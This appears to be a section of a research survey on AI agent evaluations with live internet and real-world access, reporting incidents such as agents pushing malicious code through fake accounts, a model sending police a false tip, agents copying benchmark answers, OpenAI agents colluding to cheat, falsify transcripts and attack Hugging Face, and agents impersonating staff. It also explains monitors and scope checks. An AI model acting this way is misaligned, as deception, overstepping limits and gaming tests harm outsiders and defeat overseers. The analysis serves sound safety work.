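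The newest Claude models attempted delivery far less often than Mythos 5, and one of them, Opus 5.5, never did, so skill does not fully explain how often a model tries. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the lower rates come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. Until that question is settled, low rates in simulation are a poor reason to give a model open access again.

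### What limited the damage

The maintainer recognised the malicious change and refused to approve it, despite the pressure from the fake accounts. In another case, a member of the public suspected that some of the agent's code was malicious and opened it in a purpose-built isolated environment. The agents explored their sandbox, as agents often do, but none tried to break out of it or attack AISI's systems.

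By the time AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic and staff ended the runs, the agents had been acting on outsiders for up to three days. The most important controls belonged to other people, who did not know they were protecting the public from a government test. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

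This kind of vigilance works less well as attempts accumulate. If a careful reviewer catches 95 per cent of malicious changes, a single attempt has a 5 per cent chance of getting through, but the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts gets through is about 40 per cent. A more capable agent would also write malicious changes that are harder to recognise.

AISI found no real-world harm from the test, though it says some of the actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. That finding is reassuring about the worst outcomes, such as a malicious program spreading to the project's users. But the test still made work for outsiders. A maintainer had to deal with a fraudulent change and with invented people arguing for it. GitHub, which confirmed that some of the activity had broken its terms of service, had to help clean up what the agents left behind.

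AISI also cautions that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions. Nobody can buy these models in the configuration it tested, and it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. But an ordinary customer's agent may well have internet access, so the most distinctive features of AISI's set-up were the missing classifiers and the task of breaking into a network. The browsing test that produced the false police tip, which Anthropic disclosed in October, did not involve breaking into a network.

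### Anthropic's tests on ordinary web pages

On 9 October 2026, the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have done so
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
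- getting round limits in the tool that the model used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic told each agency involved and briefed the White House. It judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September. Readers have to rely on that judgement for most of the cases, because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and many details. It did this partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

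The Philadelphia case is easier to assess because the police gave their own account. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was working through randomly selected web pages. Its assignment was to make up example tasks for each page and then perform them. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for submitting tips.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the text the model submitted. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it remembered someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The model had invented all of this, and the website did not contain a description of the killer.

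The police found the submission in the website's records after Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip had been marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police still objected to the risk to real investigations and to grieving families. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police also criticised Anthropic for taking so long to tell them.

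### A list of forbidden actions

Unlike AISI, Anthropic had given its model explicit limits on what it could do online. Anthropic told it never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, make a purchase or submit anything destructive. Anthropic acknowledged that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

The model could therefore have sent the tip without breaking any rule it recognised. The ban on destructive submissions might have covered a false tip, but only if the model had taken into account the harm one can do to a murder investigation. The model was producing sample tasks and may have treated the form like any other set of text boxes, and filling it in was an obvious task to include.

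A list of forbidden actions protects outsiders only from the harms its authors foresaw. A list of permitted actions may instead block something harmless that the test needs. For example, if the instructions had allowed the model only to read pages, follow links and fill in fields without submitting them, it could not have used some search boxes, but that is a much smaller problem than sending the police a false statement. The evaluator can also enforce a list of permitted actions in the browser tool, so that it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

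The random choice of pages made problems even harder to foresee. Someone who picks 50 websites for a test can check each one first and remove the police forms, but that isn't possible when a program selects pages as the test runs. If one page in a thousand had a form where a false entry could hurt someone, a test that visited 5,000 pages would reach about five of them.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October post to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. AISI used the same word for the main cause of its own incident. The description fits a model that gets past a paywall or a limit in its tools, but not the false tip. Nothing had blocked Haiku 4.5, and the model was free to invent a different task. Making tasks solvable, or letting the agent give up, would not have prevented the tip.

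Better cyber safeguards probably wouldn't have helped either, because a classifier that looks for hacking is unlikely to block a few polite sentences submitted to a public form. The false tip also took no unusual skill. Evaluators who treat live access as dangerous only for their most capable models, or only in hacking tests, would have missed this case either way.

Fortune describes another case in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. In tests like these, the final click adds little to the measurement, because evaluators can already see from the transcript whether the model found the form, understood it and filled it in. An evaluator who needs to see the submission can put a copy of the form on an internal server, where the click sends nothing to anyone.

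### The suspension of live access

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations and intends to keep it off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches behaviour like this. It is also changing its model training to make such behaviour less likely.

The suspension covers much more than the company's August guidance on outside cyber evaluations, which would not have applied to Haiku 4.5 because it was a released model doing a browsing task. AISI's response to its own incident was narrower than Anthropic's, since AISI still allows internet access when an evaluator can justify it.

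A complete suspension is easy to apply and doesn't require anyone to predict which tests are dangerous. But it stops even tests whose agents only need to read current pages. A permanent ban would be hard to justify if evaluators could instead restrict what agents submit. A temporary suspension makes sense because Anthropic had just found problems in a kind of test that its earlier precautions did not address.

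The suspension applies only to evaluations, but Anthropic's post also covers internal use. An employee's agent that hits a paywall during ordinary work can still try to get around it.

### What was permitted and who bore the cost

AISI and Anthropic gave their agents internet access for different reasons. AISI's agents were meant to attack only inside a simulated network, but could use the internet to get tools. Haiku 4.5 was not meant to attack anything. Anthropic had it use live websites to see how it coped with the variety of the web, which did not require it to send anything to the sites' owners.

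Both evaluators left out an important limit. AISI gave its agents no instructions about how to treat people they met online, and Anthropic listed several things its model must not do but missed one. A written rule would probably have made more difference to Haiku 4.5 than to Mythos 5. Haiku 4.5's task gave it no reason to choose that particular form, so it could easily have chosen something else. Mythos 5 had a difficult goal and had run out of easier ways to reach it. In AISI's replays, it sometimes continued the attack even when its own notes included an instruction not to.

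The two agents also had very different effects on other people. Mythos 5 spent 34 hours on a deliberate deception that could have compromised the users of a public project. Haiku 4.5 filled in one form, and the spam label kept the submission from investigators. Without the label, detectives might have spent time on a witness who didn't exist, or a family might have heard about a false lead.

Both tests put outsiders at risk to give the evaluator information. The maintainer and the police could not have agreed to this in advance, because neither evaluator knew they would be involved. AISI's agent chose its own target, and the pages in Anthropic's test were chosen at random. An evaluator can ask for consent only if it decides beforehand which people and systems the agent may reach and restricts the agent to them.

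## Tests on working systems and with real people

Some tests deliberately use a working network, or real money, email and customers. The evaluator can then ask for consent in advance and agree on limits with whoever gives it. But the owner of a system can't consent on behalf of everyone an agent might contact through it.

### Permission from a system's owner

Companies often pay security professionals to attack their live networks, which is called penetration testing. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared ten paid professionals at this task with six existing AI agents and ARTEMIS, an agent they had built. The target was a large research university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines.

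The university's IT staff knew about the test and helped run it. The rules limited the test to 12 sections of the network, excluding the university's other systems and its outside suppliers. They also banned phishing and other deception, so no student or employee should have received a message from an agent.

A researcher watched every agent live and could stop it by ending its program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. A member of the IT staff also watched the network, because a large scan alone can overload a service. The researchers saw no out-of-scope or unsafe actions, and all the flaws were fixed before publication.

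The better of two ARTEMIS versions reported 11 flaws, nine of them valid, and finished ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It cost about $59 an hour to run, roughly the same as a professional. The other version cost $18 an hour and came seventh overall.

The clean safety record is weaker evidence about newer agents. ARTEMIS used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and later models have been more persistent in looking for ways around obstacles. Live supervision is also hard to scale. Each version of ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, so watching 5,000 such runs would take 80,000 hours.

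The university's cooperation made the test safer but less realistic. Its IT staff approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the results don't show whether ARTEMIS could have got past defenders who were trying to stop it.

### People who agreed to take part

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied how agents treat the people who talk to them. They gave six agents email accounts, access to a private chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, whose interests it was supposed to serve. Over two weeks, twenty volunteer AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

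They often succeeded. An agent called Ash gave someone who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. It also wiped its own email set-up to protect another person's secret, but the message it was trying to delete remained on the provider's server. Another time, it accepted an impostor as its owner and deleted its own memory files.

In one privacy test, the researchers invented an owner with a bank account number and other personal details, and the agent disclosed them. This is a good way to test for leaks without harming a real person.

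Other parts of the study gave people less protection. The agents could send real email and post on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. Ash published a post that named six researchers at the lab without asking them, and one complained. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner gave it a fabricated accusation against a named person and told it to warn everyone. Ash emailed its whole contact list and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, where its account happened to be suspended. Someone who volunteers to attack an agent has not obviously agreed to appear in its public posts or to receive a false alarm.

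Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs limited contact with outsiders more strictly when they opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which a Claude model nicknamed Claudius spent about a month choosing the stock, setting the prices and dealing with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Claudius could not send real emails, and Andon Labs' staff posed as its wholesalers without telling it.

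Claudius lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also invented an employee of Andon Labs and, when a real employee corrected it, threatened to find someone else to restock the shop. It even claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. With a working email account, it could have involved real companies in this confusion.

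Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which the companies used newer models and added shops in New York and London. Claudius could now browse the web but still could not pay for anything, so a person had to check each purchase. The agents running the business agreed to fix the price of a large onion order months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Later, Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to exploit the system in their own newsroom.

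### People who did not agree

The AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives agents computers and email accounts and publishes a record of what they do. On 22 December 2025, its staff asked ten agents to perform as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed they appreciated it.

According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own page about that week, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to developers and educators. The page's AI-written summary reports that they had counted 157 acts by Christmas Day, but it mentions only one warm reply from a recipient. The agents checked that each email was sent, which was much easier than finding out whether the recipient wanted it.

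One email went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, who responded furiously on social media. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the project's public records to reconstruct how Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address and wrote the message. The email included a notice that conversations with the agent, including any reply from Pike, were public by default, but he had never agreed to hear from the agent. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied "Stop" to a similar email.

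The project had received an earlier warning. In two weeks that autumn, four of its agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained errors, and most went to addresses the agents had invented, which accidentally kept many from reaching the intended recipients. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, later said that the team should probably have changed the agents' instructions at that point. The team changed them on 26 December, banning unsolicited emails and then contributions and comments on GitHub.

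In 2026, Andon Labs began running businesses with real suppliers. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access for a shop in San Francisco, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* says the company describes the café as a "controlled experiment".

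The café's customers can read about the experiment on a screen there, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, and Euronews (2026) interviewed a student who had come because an AI was in charge. The two full-time workers Luna hired have some protection because Andon Labs itself employs them, with guaranteed pay, according to Fortune (2026). But daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the company's announcement, reports that Luna hid that it was an AI from some job applicants when it thought the truth would put them off. Those applicants could not give informed consent to an interview with an AI.

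Suppliers and officials had even less say. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona's application to the police for outdoor seating. Mona included its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. When Mona makes a mistake in an order, it often sends the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the agent also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

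### Who could stop the agents

In all five cases, the evaluators controlled the agents' own machines or accounts, or had permission from the owner of the target. The evaluators differed much more in how they treated other people.

| Test | Consent of the system's owner | Consent of people contacted | A human able to stop the agent | Whether the effects could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | The university agreed in advance | The rules banned deceptive contact | A researcher watched throughout | Staff fixed the flaws; copied data would have been harder to recover |
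| Agents of Chaos | The researchers ran the agents' machines | Volunteers agreed to test the agents, but not clearly to everything the agents sent or published | Owners could intervene but did not watch constantly | Owners could rebuild files and accounts, but not recall emails |
| Project Vend | Anthropic hosted the shop | Employees and reporters knew about the test | Staff could step in and, in the second phase, checked purchases | Mostly, because the main losses were money |
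| AI Village | The project supplied the accounts | Recipients had not agreed | Staff stepped in after complaints | No |
| Stockholm café | Andon Labs supplied the premises | Customers could read about the test; suppliers and officials had not opted in | Andon Labs could intervene, but some messages went out unchecked | Some orders could be cancelled, but not the time spent on them |

The AI Village's agents stopped sending thank-you emails when the staff told them to, but the staff did so only after four days of emails. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, two agents that a volunteer had told to respond to each other kept going for at least nine days. An evaluator who keeps copies of the files can reasonably check once a day on an agent that only edits files. But a person has to review an email before the agent sends it, because nobody can reliably take it back.

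Andon Labs used this kind of review when Luna recommended dismissing a worker at its San Francisco shop. People at the company reviewed the recommendation before carrying it out.

### What a closed sandbox would have missed

The university test showed a difference that a standard benchmark had missed. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent inside ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent inside an older agent program. Lin and colleagues attribute that gap to chance. On the live network, where they scored each flaw for difficulty and severity, GPT-5 earned 53.2 points inside ARTEMIS and 19.4 inside the older program. These scores come from single runs, but the gap suggests that short exercises can't measure how well an agent organises a long attack.

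The live network also contained things that a designer might not think to include. One old server used such outdated encryption that modern browsers would not open its web page. The professionals who tried it gave up, but ARTEMIS worked from the command line and got in. However, ARTEMIS had trouble using a graphical interface, so it missed a serious flaw that 80 per cent of the professionals found.

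A large enough closed copy of the network could have revealed all of this, and Lin and colleagues plan to build copies for future tests. But they know to include the old server only because the live test showed that it matters, so the best use of a live test may be to find out what a closed copy should contain.

The shop and the *Agents of Chaos* study benefited mainly from having inventive people interact with the AI. Andon Labs already had a simulated vending business, but its designers would have had to think of the onion contract themselves to include it. In *Agents of Chaos*, several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded. One success was enough because Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that agents could fail in such ways, not to measure how often they do.

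In both studies, the researchers could have made most of these discoveries without involving strangers. The shop's first phase had no real suppliers, and the volunteers could have carried out most of their attacks through a private mail server and a copy of Moltbook. Those substitutes would also have kept the false accusation and the researchers' names off the public internet.

The AI Village depended more on outsiders. A closed test could have shown that its agents would send hundreds of emails and treat each one as a success, but not how recipients would feel. Binksmith said the reaction was more negative than the team had expected, so the team did learn something. Volunteers could have supplied some of that information, although people who have agreed to receive emails from an AI will probably mind them less.

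### The objection on behalf of bystanders

Willison argues that the AI Village missed the point when it discussed errors in its agents' earlier emails. Even an accurate email would have taken a stranger's time, and no person had decided it was worth sending. Willison considers the café worse, because suppliers had to correct its mistakes and police had to read its application.

Binksmith replied that researchers need to give agents real accounts to learn how well the agents do real work, such as running a shop or organising an event. Binksmith also expected the kindness emails to waste very little time. That may be true for each recipient, but if 300 people each spend two minutes on an email, the project has used ten hours of other people's time. Lost time is also not the only objection, since Pike complained about being thanked by a machine at all.

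A better defence of the café is that suppliers expect orders from strangers, some of whom are disorganised, and anyone may apply for a permit. A new human manager could have made the same mistakes without asking anyone's consent. This defence works for ordinary orders, which suppliers are paid to handle. It doesn't cover impersonating employees, and it is weaker for repeated mistakes that the company could have caught by reading the agent's messages first.

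Willison proposes having a person approve any outbound action that affects other people. The evaluator would lose little by holding a message back, as with the final click on a web form. The workload can also be manageable. On the first day of the kindness week, Claude Opus sent 11 emails and Claude Haiku sent 24, and one person could have read all 35 in under an hour.

Requiring approval might not have stopped them. The AI Village's staff had not expected recipients to object so strongly, and might have read and approved all 35 polite thank-you notes. A reviewer can catch a false claim or an absurd order, but only the recipient can say whether the contact is welcome. The evaluator therefore needs to find willing recipients before an agent starts writing messages that nobody would ordinarily expect.

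## When access lets the agent find the answers

Real access can spoil a test's results even if the agent never affects an outsider. In the *CTFusion* experiment, for example, agents with a search tool copied flags. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes similar cases in tests at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that makes the result invalid. Under this definition, an agent can cheat without intending to and without breaking any rule in its prompt.

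Hamin and Edelman distinguish *solution contamination*, where the agent finds information that gives away the solution, from *grader gaming*, where it exploits a weakness in the automated scoring. Network access leads most directly to contamination, but it can also help an agent learn how the scoring works.

### From a package site to the answer key

Researchers often publish a benchmark's tasks and solutions so that others can repeat their tests. Many put them on GitHub, which also hosts tools that an agent may legitimately need. An evaluator who allows access to GitHub so that the agent can install software therefore also gives it access to the answers. The agent checks which sites it can reach, recognises the benchmark, copies its repository and reads the solution. It then submits the correct flag without having bypassed any control, and a scorer that checks only the flag counts the task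 as solved.

In August 2026, the US company Frontier Security reported a case like this. It was testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that anyone can download, in an environment built with AISI's Inspect framework. According to *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026), the network settings blocked most of the web but allowed sites used for maintaining software packages, including GitHub. Kimi K3 found that it could reach GitHub, copied the benchmark's official repository and read the answer instead of solving the task.

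The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) calls this an escape. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* argues that it wasn't one, because the allowlist permitted the connection. Frontier Security had not meant to provide internet access, so "misconfiguration" is a better description.

Frontier Security and AISI disagree about who was responsible. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI called the company's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that Inspect's users must configure its controls themselves. Whoever was responsible, a tester could have found the gap beforehand by checking whether any permitted site hosted the benchmark.

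Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, took the case as a sign that Kimi K3 lacks the internal guardrails of other models. One case is weak evidence for that, and AISI had already found that every OpenAI and Anthropic model in a similar study tried to cheat.

Even with GitHub removed from the allowlist, agents could still find the answers through a package manager. In SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, agents must fix real bugs in open-source projects that the projects' developers have since fixed. Hamin and Edelman found that some models read newer versions of the code on GitHub and others installed newer versions with a package manager. A package service can therefore leak the answer even if it supplies only packages. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to limit each task to versions released before the fix.

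### How often agents cheat

CAISI built an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. The tool found successful cheating on three benchmarks, including an internal one called CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. The rates Hamin and Edelman give are lower bounds.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
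| SWE-bench Verified | Read or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench | Crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

The two rates for finding answers online are low, but they are shares of all transcripts, not just the successful ones, so they can still matter for a hard benchmark. If agents succeeded in 2 per cent of runs, and succeeded by copying answers in 0.3 per cent, copying would account for 15 per cent of the successes. The highest rate, on CVE-Bench, came from grader gaming, which an agent can do with the network closed.

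AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts attempts as well as successes, and includes any action that is out of scope or against the rules, such as attacking a system other than the target. CyberScoop lists the models tested as three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. All five tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating at 14.1 per cent. These figures are not comparable with CAISI's, because many of the attempts failed and many did not involve looking up answers.

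AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that how developers train a model has a large influence. But a more capable model can do more damage when it cheats. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

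### What copied answers do to a score

If an agent can solve a share p of a benchmark's tasks by itself and finds published answers to a share q of the rest, its score is p + (1 − p)q. An agent that solves 40 per cent of the tasks and finds answers to a quarter of the others scores 55 per cent. It outscores an agent that solves 50 per cent and never looks anything up, although it is the weaker of the two. Nobody can recover p from the score alone, because a stronger agent that copies less could get the same score.

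Cheating can also make a model look weaker than it is. An agent that spends most of its run searching for an answer key may fail a task it could have solved in the same time. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents spent days looking for ways to cheat on ExploitGym.

### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, is the most detailed account of what those agents were trying to do. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. METR believes this material covers a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

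OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each in its own sandbox. Each agent had instructions to break into its target program using one particular flaw, and a warning that it would fail if it used any other method. But in an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the benchmark's targets, the intended flaw is not exploitable. The benchmark's developers included these targets unintentionally, because it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable.

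On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking other agents for ideas. That message became the main message board. Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, writes that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that gave them the correct flag for any task in the benchmark without breaking into the target.

As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. They considered an agent "poisoned" if its transcript showed that it had already seen the flag.

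So the agents began looking for a way to make a cheat look legitimate. One agent with a large budget coordinated much of the work and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Agents also tried to tamper with the scoring and the records of their runs, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this search. METR concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, although The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had described the goal as stealing test solutions. These agents already had a way to produce the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

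The evidence about motives comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In 97 of the transcripts, the agent showed an interest in the scorer, and in 89 it hoped to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. About 60 per cent of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 per cent in solutions or records. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully. Since most agents had both motives, the earlier account seems incomplete rather than wrong.

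Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 per cent took part. METR describes one agent that refused because it considered the attack malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Agents also considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but decided against it because of ethical concerns.

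Agents often helped one another with no benefit to their own tasks. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their runs so that others could learn from them. When one agent hesitated, another pressed it to keep its commitment because the information would "save hundreds". A researcher suggested that the agents might have helped one another because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some situations, but the investigators were not allowed to pursue the question.

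### How far the findings can be trusted

The investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and could not read them all, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The same model accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to a private repository. METR found no sign that the model had lied but could not rule it out.

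OpenAI's internal research model accounted for the other 95 per cent or so. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident, so the investigators could not replay its decisions with altered evidence, as Anthropic did in its own investigation, to test whether the reasons the agents wrote down were the ones that drove their decisions.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The counts of agents and messages involved are fairly reliable because they come from logs that the investigators could cross-check, but the account of why the agents acted as they did is less certain.

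### What the affected runs can still measure

Like the agents that reused one another's notes in AISI's July test, the agents on the message board did not work independently, so even a genuine exploit may not show what one of them could do alone. In the board's first hours, agents mostly worked together on valid solutions, and some teamed up with others that had the same task.

Sharing can greatly inflate a success rate. Suppose ten agents attempt a task that each has a 10 per cent chance of solving alone. If they work separately, they will average one success. If they share whatever they find, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one finds the solution (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and then all ten can succeed. An evaluator who then treated the runs as independent would conclude that the model almost always solves the task, although an agent working alone solves it only 10 per cent of the time.

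Failures are hard to interpret too. An agent that gave up its run to help the others might have been able to solve its own task. Many agents also stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. METR did not look closely at how agents cheated when submitting their answers, so its findings don't show how much the cheating changed OpenAI's scores.

The roughly 1,200 agents that used the board were a minority, about 6 per cent if OpenAI launched 20,000. Leaving them out might not give a fair score, because the agents that began looking for a cheat usually had impossible tasks. The remaining runs would contain too few impossible tasks, so the model would appear more successful than it was on the benchmark as a whole.

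### Keeping the solutions private

Kimi K3 could not have copied the solutions if the benchmark's repository had not contained them. Evaluators can also generate a new random flag for each run, which makes any published flag useless. But the agent could still use a published walkthrough to find the new flag, so the method has to stay private as well.

Keeping solutions private prevents outside researchers from checking them for mistakes. This matters for a benchmark like ExploitGym, where a large share of the tasks turned out to be impossible. The solutions to SWE-bench Verified can't be kept private, because the fixes are part of the projects' public history. OpenAI's agents also didn't need an answer key, because they had worked out how to produce the flags themselves.

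Evaluators can also forbid agents from looking for solutions. Hamin and Edelman recommend clear rules in the prompt and a common standard for what agents may use on each benchmark. Otherwise, two institutes could give the same model different scores only because one allowed web searches. Rules make it easier to decide which runs count as cheating, but they don't prevent cheating, as the ExploitGym runs showed.

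### Reading the transcripts

CAISI warns that reading a small sample of transcripts is unlikely to reveal rare cheating. If 0.3 per cent of transcripts contain a copied answer, someone who reads 50 at random has about a 14 per cent chance of seeing at least one. At 4.8 per cent, the chance is about 91 per cent. CAISI therefore recommends using AI tools to search far more transcripts than people can read.

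These tools miss cases too. AISI revised its tools several times to reduce false alarms and still treats their results as a lower bound. Staff also review transcripts by hand before AISI publishes any capability result. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected its published results.

Reviewers need to look at what the agent did, including the files it opened and the sites it contacted, because asking the model whether it cheated is less reliable. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. Even checking the agent's actions won't show whether the model remembered an answer from its training.

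Evaluators may also lack time for a thorough review shortly before a model's release. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that in the worst case cheating can invalidate a result.

### Reporting suspect runs separately

When reviewers find suspect runs, the evaluator has to decide how to count them. Suppose an agent succeeds in 52 of 100 runs and reviewers find that it copied the answer in 12 of the 52. Counting those 12 as successes gives a score of 52 per cent, and counting them as failures gives 40 per cent. Leaving them out gives 45 per cent (40 of 88), which may be too high because agents are more likely to copy answers to tasks they can't solve.

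The agent might have solved some of the 12 tasks without copying, so its real success rate on them lies between the extremes. Publishing both figures, along with the number of suspect runs and how reviewers identified them, lets readers see how much the result depends on this choice. The range doesn't account for cheating that the reviewers missed. If half the runs are suspect, it may also be too wide to support a decision about releasing the model.

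The evaluator can narrow the range by blocking access to the answers and rerunning the suspect tasks. If the agent solves 3 of the 12, the estimate becomes 43 per cent. This would suit a case like Kimi K3's, where the tester only has to block one site. It is harder when the test measures how well an agent uses the live web, because cutting the connection would prevent the agent from using it.

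## Watching a run and stopping it

Evaluators can correct a score by reading transcripts after a test, but they can't undo an attack. To protect outsiders, they have to notice an out-of-scope action in time to stop it.

Evaluators watch a run with monitors, which are programs, often language models themselves, that read an agent's reasoning, tool calls or network traffic and flag anything suspicious. A blocking monitor checks each action before it runs and can refuse it. Other monitors alert a person while the run continues, so an action may take effect before the person can stop it. A review after the run is too late to prevent harm from that run, but it can use slower, more thorough methods and may show that other runs need to stop.

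### Telling one attack from another

In a hacking test, an authorised attack and an unauthorised one may use the same command and differ only in the address it targets. Irregular found that standard security tools flag both, because they have no information about the scope of the test. The logs are also too large for people to check by hand alone. In Irregular's incidents, the out-of-scope actions usually came hundreds of turns into a run, so a reviewer who read only the opening would have missed them.

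Most security tools are also designed to protect an organisation from attackers, whereas an evaluator has to protect everyone else from its own agent. Irregular says few tools can do this. OpenAI's experience fits that account, since the three alerts it describes, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, all concerned activity on its own infrastructure. The activity behind the last alert played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI might have taken longer to discover that attack if its agents had left the company's own systems alone.

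A monitor can avoid some of the difficulty by watching the boundary of the test instead of judging each attack. If an exercise is meant to be offline, a reply from the public internet is a warning sign whatever the agent is doing. Anthropic built a classifier on this principle in August. It detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. It then blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

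Watching the boundary would have been much less useful in AISI's July test, where the agents were allowed to use the internet. A monitor would have needed to distinguish downloading a tool from opening an account under a false name. Anthropic asks outside testers to give their monitor the scope of the exercise and have it check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic works with the tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that go out of scope.

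### How long each evaluator took to notice

| Incident | Start of the harmful activity | When the evaluator noticed | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July, when they entered its production systems | 19 July, though OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | 8 to 9 days |
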